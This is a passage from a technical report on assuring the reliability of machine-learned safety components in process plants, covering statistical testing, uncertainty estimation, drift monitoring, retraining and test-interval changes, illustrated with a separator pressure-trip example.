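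A repair can also make things worse. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The risk is greater for a neural network because it is repaired by retraining, which may change its response to every demand. A cautious owner would disregard the old network's successes but still count its failure. To support a claim of a PFD below 0.01, the retrained detector would then have to handle 472 new demands correctly.

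### When the mix of demands changes

Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of ordinary pressure rises and 20% of those that slugs cause. If slugs cause a share r of all demands, then

PFD = (1 − r) × 0.001 + r × 0.2

In the tests, slugs caused 1% of the demands, so the PFD was 0.003. After the owner connects new wells, slugs cause 10% of the demands and the PFD rises to 0.021, which is outside the SIL 2 range, although the network is unchanged. The PFD reaches the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 when slugs cause about 4.5% of the demands.

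More testing with the old mix of cases would only make the owner more confident in the wrong failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert it to another environment.

Learned components are especially vulnerable because training gives little weight to rare cases. The National Academies mention medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then used at hospitals with very different patients, such as military veterans.

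Testing each kind of demand separately helps, because a random sample of 299 demands would contain only about three slugs, whereas a separate test with 100 slugs would produce about 20 misses. The owner can then put the measured miss rates into the formula and recalculate the PFD for any mix of demands. If slugs cause 10% of demands and the total PFD must stay below 0.01, the detector may miss at most 9.1% of slugs. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 32 slugs without a miss, if the miss rate for ordinary rises is already known.

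This only works for identified kinds of demand. It also assumes that future slugs will resemble those in the test. The owner has to keep checking this assumption during operation.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

The claim "a PFD below 0.01 with 95% confidence" expresses uncertainty from both variability between demands and limited knowledge. The detector fails on some demands and not others, and 0.01 is the upper bound on the proportion it fails on. Because the testers saw only a sample of demands, they can state that bound only with a level of confidence, here 95%. More tests can tighten the claim, but they do not make the detector fail less often.

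The same distinction applies to a single prediction. Suppose the detector predicts how high the pressure will go. Noise in the transmitter and the unmeasured gas content of a slug limit the accuracy of any prediction, however much data the developers collect. The resulting uncertainty is *aleatoric*, and a better sensor may reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from too little data, for example if the network was trained on data from only three large slugs. The National Academies advise developers to separate the two. If the learning curve is still improving, more data will help.

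Three kinds of method put a number on the uncertainty of a prediction, and they guarantee very different things.

A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as a 95% probability that the pressure is between 76 and 80 bar. Developers often calculate it by assuming that the prediction errors follow a particular distribution, typically a bell curve. The stated probability is then only as reliable as that assumption, which tends to be least accurate for extreme values.

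An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained with different starting values or different parts of the data. If five networks predict peaks of 73, 78, 79, 84 and 90 bar, the disagreement is a good reason for caution. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right, because five networks trained on a simulator without slugs may all wrongly predict 74 bar for the first real slug.

*Conformal prediction* does offer a guarantee, without assuming any shape for the errors:

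1. The developers set aside some episodes that they did not use in training, say 999.
2. They compare the predicted and actual peak pressure in each one and sort the errors by size.
3. They take the 950th smallest error, say 1.8 bar.
4. They report every new prediction as a range of 1.8 bar either side.

If the new episode comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The range therefore contains the actual peak with a probability of at least 95%, however poor the network is, though a poor network produces wide ranges.

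The guarantee is an average over all episodes. If slugs make up 1% of episodes, the ranges could be right for 96% of ordinary episodes and wrong for every slug, and still be right 95% of the time overall. If slugs then rise to 10% of episodes, the overall figure drops to 86%.

The developers can calibrate the ranges for slugs separately, but they need at least 19 slugs for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. The guarantee applies to slugs on average, so the largest ones could still fall outside the range every time. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

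Uncertainty estimates are still useful because the system can act on them. The National Academies give the example of a car that slows down to get a better look when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. Similarly, the separator's detector could trip whenever the upper end of its uncertainty range exceeded a limit. But a 95% range misses the true value one time in 20, so it cannot by itself support a PFD of 0.01.

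### Simulation and rare-event sampling

A simulator can produce far more demands than a plant or a test rig, but plain random simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. Estimating a PFD to within about 10% (one standard error) takes roughly 100 divided by the PFD runs, or about a million if the detector fails on one simulated demand in 10,000.

Suppose the detector misses only large slugs, which cause one demand in 1,000, and it misses a tenth of them. The testers can then simulate only large slugs, estimate the share the detector misses and multiply that share by 0.001. This takes 900 runs for the same precision.

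*Importance sampling* is the general form of this idea. The testers draw dangerous inputs more often than they occur in the plant and correct for it with weights:

PFD ≈ average of wrong(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

As in Pai's formula, wrong(x) is 1 for a failure and P(x) is the probability of input x in the plant. Q(x) is the probability of x in the simulated sample.

Testers can use fewer runs only if they know which conditions make the detector fail. The 900 runs contain no ordinary pressure rises, so if the detector also fails on one in 10,000 of those, the true PFD is twice the estimate. To rule that out at 95% confidence, the testers would still need 29,956 ordinary runs without a failure. The weights can also be wrong: if large slugs are three times as common as in the plant's records, the true PFD is three times the estimate.

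*Splitting* needs less advance knowledge. To estimate how often the learned controller drives the pressure to 80 bar, the testers could set stages at 73, 76, 78 and 80 bar. They save the state of every run that reaches 73 bar and start new runs from there with different random disturbances, then do the same at 76 and 78 bar. If a tenth of the runs reach the first stage, and a tenth of those started at each stage reach the next, the overall probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, 14,400 runs replace the million. This saving largely disappears if the danger is one sudden wrong command, because reaching the first stage is then nearly as rare as reaching 80 bar.

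Neither method reduces the simulator's own error. Let d be the share of real demands on which the detector fails although the simulator shows it succeeding. The true PFD can then be as high as the simulated PFD plus d. If the simulated PFD is 0.0001 and d is 0.001, the true PFD could be as high as 0.0011, mostly because of the simulator's error.

The testers can estimate d by replaying real episodes in the simulator, but the formula for failure-free demands also applies here. They need 2,995 real episodes without such a mismatch to show that d is below 0.001. A company with 299 recorded episodes can show only that d is below 0.01, however many simulated runs it performs. Knowledge of the physics may justify more trust in the simulator, but that engineering argument needs its own evidence.

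### Conservative Bayesian inference

The classical formula leaves out what the assessor knew before the tests, for example from proofs or from how the developers worked. Its result is also awkward to interpret, because 95% confidence means that a detector with a PFD above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the PFD has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

Bayesian inference gives that probability. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every range of possible PFDs, and updates it with the test results. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that gives the least favourable result while agreeing with those statements.

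Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars that also fits the detector. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident before the tests that the PFD is at most 0.0001, and wants to claim that it is below 0.001. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001. It puts the other 10% just above 0.001, where an unacceptable detector has the best chance of passing. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

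0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 in the classical calculation. The result changes greatly with the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in a PFD of at most 0.0001 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no tests, so the reasons for the initial figure matter as much as the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, turned out to be as reliable as hoped. Such a record may exist for conventional trips, but there is little evidence of this kind for learned detectors, so starting with 90% confidence in them would be hard to defend. With a starting confidence of 10%, the method requires nearly twice as many tests as the classical formula.

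The same pattern holds for cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show at 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate that 69 million miles are enough with 90% initial confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but that 476 million are needed with 10%. They note that this initial confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, since conventional methods can verify those.

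Their method can also use evidence from an old version of the car to assess a new one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The assessor's strong initial confidence applied to the old version, and believing that the new one is probably no worse is a weak substitute for that confidence.

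The type of claim matters too. Salako and Muhammad return to the claim that the next 46 demands will succeed with 99% probability. In one of their examples, they replace the assumption that all PFDs are equally likely with a few statements that are consistent with it. Under the least favourable prior consistent with those statements, the claim requires 46,861 failure-free demands instead of 4,602, or 52,320 demands if there is one failure. The tenfold difference comes entirely from detail in the original prior that the assessor had not justified.

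All these calculations assume independent demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined the effect of some doubt about this assumption. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that the PFD is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴, the limit for SIL 4. At first, each success increases confidence in the claim. But if the assessor assigns any probability to successes and failures occurring in clusters, further successes eventually reduce that confidence. A very long run without failures may mean that the tests were too easy or that the judge overlooked failures.

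If the software may be free of faults, confidence does not collapse, but it can level off too low. With 70% initial confidence that the software is fault-free and 10% in clustering, the formula of Salako and Zhao gives a ceiling of 87.5%, so no number of successful tests could raise confidence to 95%. Salako and Zhao do not expect software that relies on machine learning to be fault-free, at least in self-driving cars.

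### The classic limits

The best-known arguments against statistical testing concern much stricter requirements than the separator's. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

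Another approach is to repair faults and extrapolate the improvement, which Butler and Finelli tried with data from six programs. By this extrapolation, one of the programs would reach the target only after developers removed 23 faults, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that often cause failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one brings little improvement. After 40 failures in a military-style command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure; after 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

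They object that nobody can demonstrate that a complex program meets the aviation requirement, but they do not consider the requirement itself unreasonable. At 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Past success is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If every PFD is equally likely before the first demand, a component that has handled 1,000 demands correctly has only about an even chance of handling the next 1,000 without a failure.

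Later work has weakened these arguments in some cases. One approach starts from confidence that a program has no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure of this, the program has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of demands without failure. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed to test this theory by experiment. The approach might help in assessing a simple trip, but it is unlikely to help much with a learned detector.

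Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the number of tests needed when the assessor has good evidence from other sources. Salako and Muhammad concede that a claim of ultra-high reliability must rest mostly on this initial evidence. Testing alone therefore still cannot establish reliability at that level.

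Strigini (2025) concludes from this history that writing out the probabilistic argument can show that a claim is outlandish. It can also lead to a more modest claim that engineers can support, and identify the evidence they still have to find.

### Which SIL claims testing can support

Reliability is easier to demonstrate by testing for low-demand safety functions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could demonstrate even aviation-level reliability in about 16 days. They considered this optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to test and someone has to check each answer. The ten minutes needed for each test of the separator's detector is more realistic.

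Almost any project can achieve the 29 demands without a failure needed for the SIL 1 range. The 299 needed for SIL 2 are realistic for the pressure detector if the developers can show that the rig produces the same pressure rises as the wells. They are much harder to achieve for a fire camera, which would need 299 separate fires in representative weather, light and smoke.

A SIL 3 claim based on testing alone is doubtful. Three weeks on the rig would provide the 2,995 demands, but the rig, the judge and the assumed mix of demands would together have to introduce an error well below one in a thousand, and tests alone cannot establish that. A supplier could make the claim more credible with a proof or an independent conventional channel, but the claim would then no longer rest on testing alone. For SIL 4, the same errors would have to stay below one in ten thousand, and testing alone is not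 a realistic basis for such a claim.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing most strongly for validation at SIL 4, even though Part 7 says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. A learned detector that passed 299 demands would still have to meet the standard's development requirements.

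## Keeping barriers valid after changes and drift

A test result or a proof describes a learned component and its plant at one point in time, and both will change. *Digitalization of safety using digital twins in engineering and operation* (Ottermo, Håbrekke and colleagues, 2025) gives two to four years for designing a safety function and 20 to 40 years for operating it. In that time, the separator will receive gas from new wells, its valves will wear, and someone will want to retrain its controller.

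### What to watch

Norwegian guidance on following up safety functions is older than the current interest in AI. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, covered performance indicators with target values. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates that work and includes methods for revising failure rates and test intervals. Ottermo and colleagues list the records a company needs, including demands, proof tests, failures, diagnostics and bypasses. Bypasses are easy to neglect, but a trip switched off for 44 hours a year is unavailable 0.5% of the time, which doubles a PFD of 0.005.

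A learned controller adds some indicators and makes others more important:

| Indicator | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|
| Demands on the trip | The controller or the wells no longer match the risk calculation |
| Near-trips, in which the pressure passes 75 bar but stays below 80 | The safety margin is shrinking |
| Monitor activations | The controller makes more dangerous errors, or the monitor gives more false alarms |
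| Operator overrides | The controller behaves oddly, or operators have stopped trusting it |
| Input drift | Conditions are moving away from the training data |
| Faults found in proof tests | Equipment is ageing faster than assumed, or condition monitoring misses faults |

A fall can matter too. If overrides stop while near-trips continue, the operators may have become complacent.

Demands on the trip are the most direct measure, but they are too rare to give an early warning. The separator can tolerate 0.2 demands a year. Suppose the owner investigates whenever two or more occur in the same year, which would happen by chance in about 2% of years. If the true rate doubled to 0.4, this rule would trigger an investigation in only 6% of years. Near-trips are frequent enough to reveal a change sooner. If 12 a year are normal and the owner investigates at 20, false alarms are about as rare, but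 a doubling would have an 82% chance of triggering an investigation within a year.

Recording near-trips works only for problems that cause near-trips before they cause demands on the barrier. A controller that compensates for a sticking valve can keep the pressure steady until the valve jams, so the owner should also record the size of the controller's valve commands.

Ottermo (2023), in *New knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*, reports that companies need considerable manual effort to extract and interpret data on the condition of their equipment. Ottermo and colleagues have since tried a standard data format on 15 safety functions from each of the Castberg and Sverdrup oil fields. Those trials concern data exchange and do not measure how well the barriers perform.

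### Data drift and concept drift

*Data drift* is a change in the inputs a component receives, but the right response to each input stays the same. New wells that produce more slugs cause data drift on the separator, and can raise a detector's PFD even though its network is unchanged.

*Concept drift* is a change in the right response to the same input. Suppose deposits narrow the gas outlet until it passes 40% less gas at every valve opening. Balancing full inflow then takes an opening of 67% instead of 40%. The two-neuron controller from the verification example opens the valve to at most 62% at 80 bar, so at full inflow the pressure climbs until the trip acts. The proof that this controller never causes a trip is still mathematically correct, but it relies on a model of the plant that is out of date.

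Authors use these terms differently. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, use "data drift" for both kinds. They call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*, and a change in the categories or decision rules *semantic shift*. Myklebust and colleagues give a new camera with a different resolution as an example of concept drift. By the definitions above it is data drift, because the new camera changes the images but not what counts as a fire.

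Data drift and concept drift need different checks. Engineers can find data drift by comparing this month's inflow, temperature and pressure with the training data. Concept drift can leave every reading within the range of the training data, so engineers have to compare the component's output with what happened afterwards. This is fairly easy for the pressure controller. At half inflow, the narrowed outlet would make the pressure settle at about 72.3 bar instead of 71 or lower, long before full inflow caused a trip. Engineers get almost no such feedback on a fire camera, because fires are so rare.

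A drift alarm does not prove that the component is failing. Flehmig and colleagues describe a dispute over whether detectors should flag covariate shift at all. The argument against is that a robust model should cope with it, so the alarms would often be false. They propose a second layer that reveals the system's internal operations, so a person can judge whether to switch to a fallback. The proposal is for *agentic* systems, which pursue goals with little direct oversight. It is a concept that they have not tested in an experiment, and it assumes perfect testing before deployment.

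Data from plants would help an owner decide how often to check for drift. Havtil expects AI models to lose accuracy as conditions change and to need more continuous monitoring than traditional systems. But in 2025 it had no criteria for reporting AI incidents and had seen no systematic reporting within the companies, so a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the models in service are stable. Ringstad and colleagues also warn that companies may not set aside resources to maintain their models.

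### What a proof test can reveal

A trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is roughly its failure rate multiplied by half the test interval. A valve that closes during a test is not stuck at that time, so the period in which it could have failed unnoticed starts again from that test.

If the detector passes the same test every year, the tenth pass gives no more evidence about gaps in its training than the first did, because those gaps do not develop between tests.

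A learned function still needs periodic tests, and three kinds are useful:

- Technicians replay stored inputs on the installed hardware and compare the outputs with the approved ones. This can reveal corrupted weights or an undocumented update.
- They expose the fire camera to a test flame. This can reveal a dirty lens, a broken cable or a camera that points the wrong way.
- Engineers run episodes recorded since the last review, which the network has never seen. This can reveal drift and gaps in training.

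The last test is closer to a new validation than to a proof test. If the detector misses 20% of slugs, a test with ten newly recorded slugs has an 89% chance of exposing at least one miss. Someone has to decide independently what the right response to each slug was.

### Retraining as a modification

Retraining replaces the AI component with a new one, so it is more than routine maintenance. In functional safety, engineers who change a safety-related system return to the earliest phase the change affects and repeat the work from there. Myklebust and colleagues add a similar loop to the lifecycle in IEC 61511. Monitoring leads to a decision on retraining, and the team then returns to training or to an earlier phase. They point out that existing functional safety standards do not cover these extra phases.

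The separator's controller needs no SIL, but the risk calculation depends on its demand rate, so the owner has good reason to apply the same discipline:

1. An engineer states why the controller needs retraining and lists every claim, limit and barrier that depends on it. This is the *impact analysis*.
2. The developers retrain the network offline and record the data, simulator and settings.
3. They repeat all earlier tests (regression testing), including every episode that once caused a problem.
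4. A separate team repeats the proofs and tests the network on new data.
5. The person responsible for the barriers approves the change.
6. The plant returns the controller to service in stages, with a tested way back.

Retraining a neural network may change any of its responses, so the impact analysis is harder than for ordinary code, where a change may affect only one module.

Regression tests need to compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose the old network mishandled 20 of 1,000 test slugs and the new one mishandles 15. The total has improved, but nine of the 15 could be slugs the old network handled correctly. If those nine resemble the slugs this field produces most often, the retrained controller is worse for the plant.

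Operating history does not transfer easily to the new network. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, consider it an open question whether the "proven in use" argument from conventional safety standards can be applied directly to AI. The argument requires documented conditions of use, a record of dangerous failures, and an analysis of how the planned use differs from past use.

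#### Staged return and rollback

The new network can first run in *shadow mode*, in which it receives live readings and calculates commands that never reach the valve. Engineers compare these commands with those of the controller operating the valve. The network can then propose settings to an operator, as at the ENEOS column, and later control the valve within narrow limits.

Shadow mode cannot fully test a controller. The pressure responds to the commands of the controller in charge, so the test cannot show whether the new network's own corrections would make the pressure swing. Only simulation and cautious live control can show that.

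To make a rollback possible, engineers have to keep the old weights, software and monitor thresholds together, because an old network with new thresholds is another untested combination. Rolling back is not always safe. For example, if the engineers retrained the controller because deposits had narrowed the outlet, the old version no longer suits the plant, and they should return to the conventional fallback controller instead.

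#### Changes elsewhere

Some changes need an impact analysis even when the network itself is unchanged. Myklebust and colleagues list changes to the software that supplies the AI's data as one of the problems that can arise in operation, and want staff to report such changes to the people responsible. A new filter on transmitter A is one example. An advisory tool that runs on a supplier's language model can also change suddenly if the supplier replaces the model, so the contract should specify a fixed model version.

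### Separating monitoring, supervision and updating

The architecture that Myklebust and colleagues proposed divides these tasks among an AI monitor, a human supervisor and an offline updating component. The monitor also calculates an index of how far the AI has degraded, and the updating component has to deliver a network that is re-verified as well as retrained.

The separation protects against an error that affects every step of the process. Suppose transmitter A drifts until it reads 2 bar too low. A program that handled every step would retrain the network on the false pressures, test it against the same readings and report that performance had recovered. A supervisor who compared transmitters A and B would stop the update.

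The scheme depends on choosing the right supervisor. A control-room operator can switch to the fallback, but seldom has the time or knowledge to judge a new network. An engineer should therefore control the updates.

In their 2026 paper, Flehmig and colleagues applied part of this architecture to a tool for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into a confined space, the tool estimates the leak rate and predicts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown acts independently when the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4%. The researchers left out the updating component and say that the input checks and the AI monitor still need concrete implementation, so their work does not test the complete architecture.

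With an estimated leak rate, the tool's predictions were wrong by 2.5 percentage points on average, which is large compared with a limit of 4%. It severely underestimated the largest leaks, for which it had little training data. Flehmig and colleagues accept these errors because the shutdown does not depend on the tool. They place the tool at usage level D, where TR 5469 permits learning in service.

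That classification is debatable. If operators wait because a forecast is reassuring, the shutdown will have to act more often. TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as its example of level C, where learning in service is not allowed.

### The case against learning in service

A component that keeps learning could adapt to slow changes in the wells without waiting months for approval. Flehmig and colleagues' 2025 chapter suggests that adaptive systems may handle semantic shift better than systems that need retraining, but considers current adaptation methods insufficient.

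For a safety function, the objections are stronger:

- Tests and proofs apply to one set of weights. If the weights change every day, the evidence expires every day.
- The function has almost nothing to learn from. A trip that faces one demand in five years sees a safe process the rest of the time, so online training would mostly teach it not to trip.
- Frequent ordinary readings can displace what the network learned about rare events. A controller that reads the pressure once a second receives about 2.6 million readings a month, of which perhaps one short episode involves a large slug.
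- A faulty sensor or an attacker can teach the network the wrong response.

Ringstad and colleagues similarly warn that a model that adapts itself may no longer perform as it did when a company qualified it. They want qualification to continue throughout the life cycle.

If a controller needs to adapt, the designers can limit the adaptation to a range they have verified in advance. The two-neuron controller always opens the valve at least 40% between 73 and 80 bar, and the rule requires at least 30%. An adjustment that lowers the opening by at most ten percentage points would therefore still satisfy the rule, whatever the controller learned. The designers would have to repeat the proof about the vessel's pressure with the adjustment included.

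### An AI tool that extends test intervals

AI can also weaken a barrier through the maintenance plan. Suppose a learned tool reports that the separator's trip and relief valve are in good condition and recommends testing both every two years instead of every year. The trip has a failure rate of 0.01 a year, so its PFD rises from 0.005 to 0.01, which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The relief valve's PFD rises from 0.01 to 0.02. With the conventional controller, which causes 0.1 demands a year, and an alarm and operator that fail one time in ten, the vessel's failure frequency is

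0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This is four times the original 5 × 10⁻⁷ and twice the tolerable frequency, although nobody has redesigned a barrier.

The timing of the tests also affects the frequency. If the crew tests both devices on the same day, the probability of a hidden fault peaks in both at the same time, just before the next test, and the frequency is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Testing them a year apart lowers it to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. A planning tool that combines tests to save downtime would choose the same-day schedule, which has the higher frequency.

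#### What early detection gains

The tool also has a benefit, because it may find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the next test. If it finds a share c of them soon after they appear, and the crew repairs them quickly, then

PFD ≈ (1 − c) × failure rate × test interval / 2

The next table credits the tool only for the trip. The relief valve has no electronics and normally does not move, so the tool has little to observe.

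| Trip tested every | Relief valve tested every | Trip faults found early | Vessel failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | None | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 year | 1 year | 50% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 years | 1 year | None | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 years | 1 year | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 years | 2 years | None | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 years | 2 years | 50% | 10⁻⁶ |

The safest choice is to use the tool and keep the yearly tests. Lengthening the test interval for the trip alone would cancel the whole gain and return the frequency to its original value. That can still be reasonable, since tests interrupt production and can introduce faults, but only if the tool really finds half of the faults.

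That figure is doubtful because a shutdown valve stands open for months, and a seized valve can look healthy until something tries to move it. Partly closing the valve at regular intervals would give the tool better data but would not show whether the valve closes tightly.

#### Evidence for a longer interval

The owner can check whether the tool had warned of each fault that proof tests and repairs confirm. If the tool had flagged all of the first five faults, the owner could claim with 95% confidence that it finds at least half. If it had missed one, the owner would need eight faults to make the same claim. The trip's valve develops a dangerous fault about 0.008 times a year, so even 100 similar valves would take about six years to develop five faults.

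A longer interval can also be justified without AI. Hauge, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Updating the failure rates and test intervals in the operational phase*, presented a method for doing this with a plant's own experience. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* recommends grouping comparable equipment. Suppose 100 similar valves have run for three years and the yearly tests have found no dangerous faults. At the 70% confidence that IEC 61508 calls for, their failure rate is at most 0.004 a year, half the assumed value, which would support testing them every two years. A single fault would raise that limit to 0.008, and the longer interval would no longer be justified.

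Both methods and the tool's accuracy depend on complete records of dangerous faults. Proof tests are the main way to find faults the tool has missed. With a two-year interval, those faults stay hidden for a year on average instead of six months, so drift in the tool also takes longer to notice. An owner who extends the interval could keep half of the valves on yearly tests as a check.

### When to remove the AI or reduce its credit

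The owner should set the limits before start-up, while nobody has lost production to them. For the separator they could be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Two demands on the trip within 12 months | Switch to the conventional controller and investigate |
| 20 near-trips within 12 months, where 12 are normal | Review the controller and check for drift |
| A new well, or slugs larger than any in the tests | Use the conventional controller until the impact analysis is complete |
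| Installed weights that differ from the approved version | Remove the controller from service at once |
| A fault in the trip that the maintenance tool missed | Return to yearly tests and give the tool no credit until engineers have reassessed it |

These numbers are illustrative, and another plant would derive its own from its risk calculation.

Reducing the credit means entering the worse value in the calculation immediately. If the evidence suggests the learned controller now causes 0.4 demands a year, the vessel's failure frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁶, even with full credit for the alarm. Testing the trip every six months would halve its PFD and reduce the frequency to 10⁻⁶. That leaves no margin, but if the plant cannot switch controllers at once, it could cover the weeks engineers need to find the cause.

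Removing the AI also requires that the plant can run without it. The conventional controller needs its own tests and up-to-date settings, and operators need to practise using it regularly.
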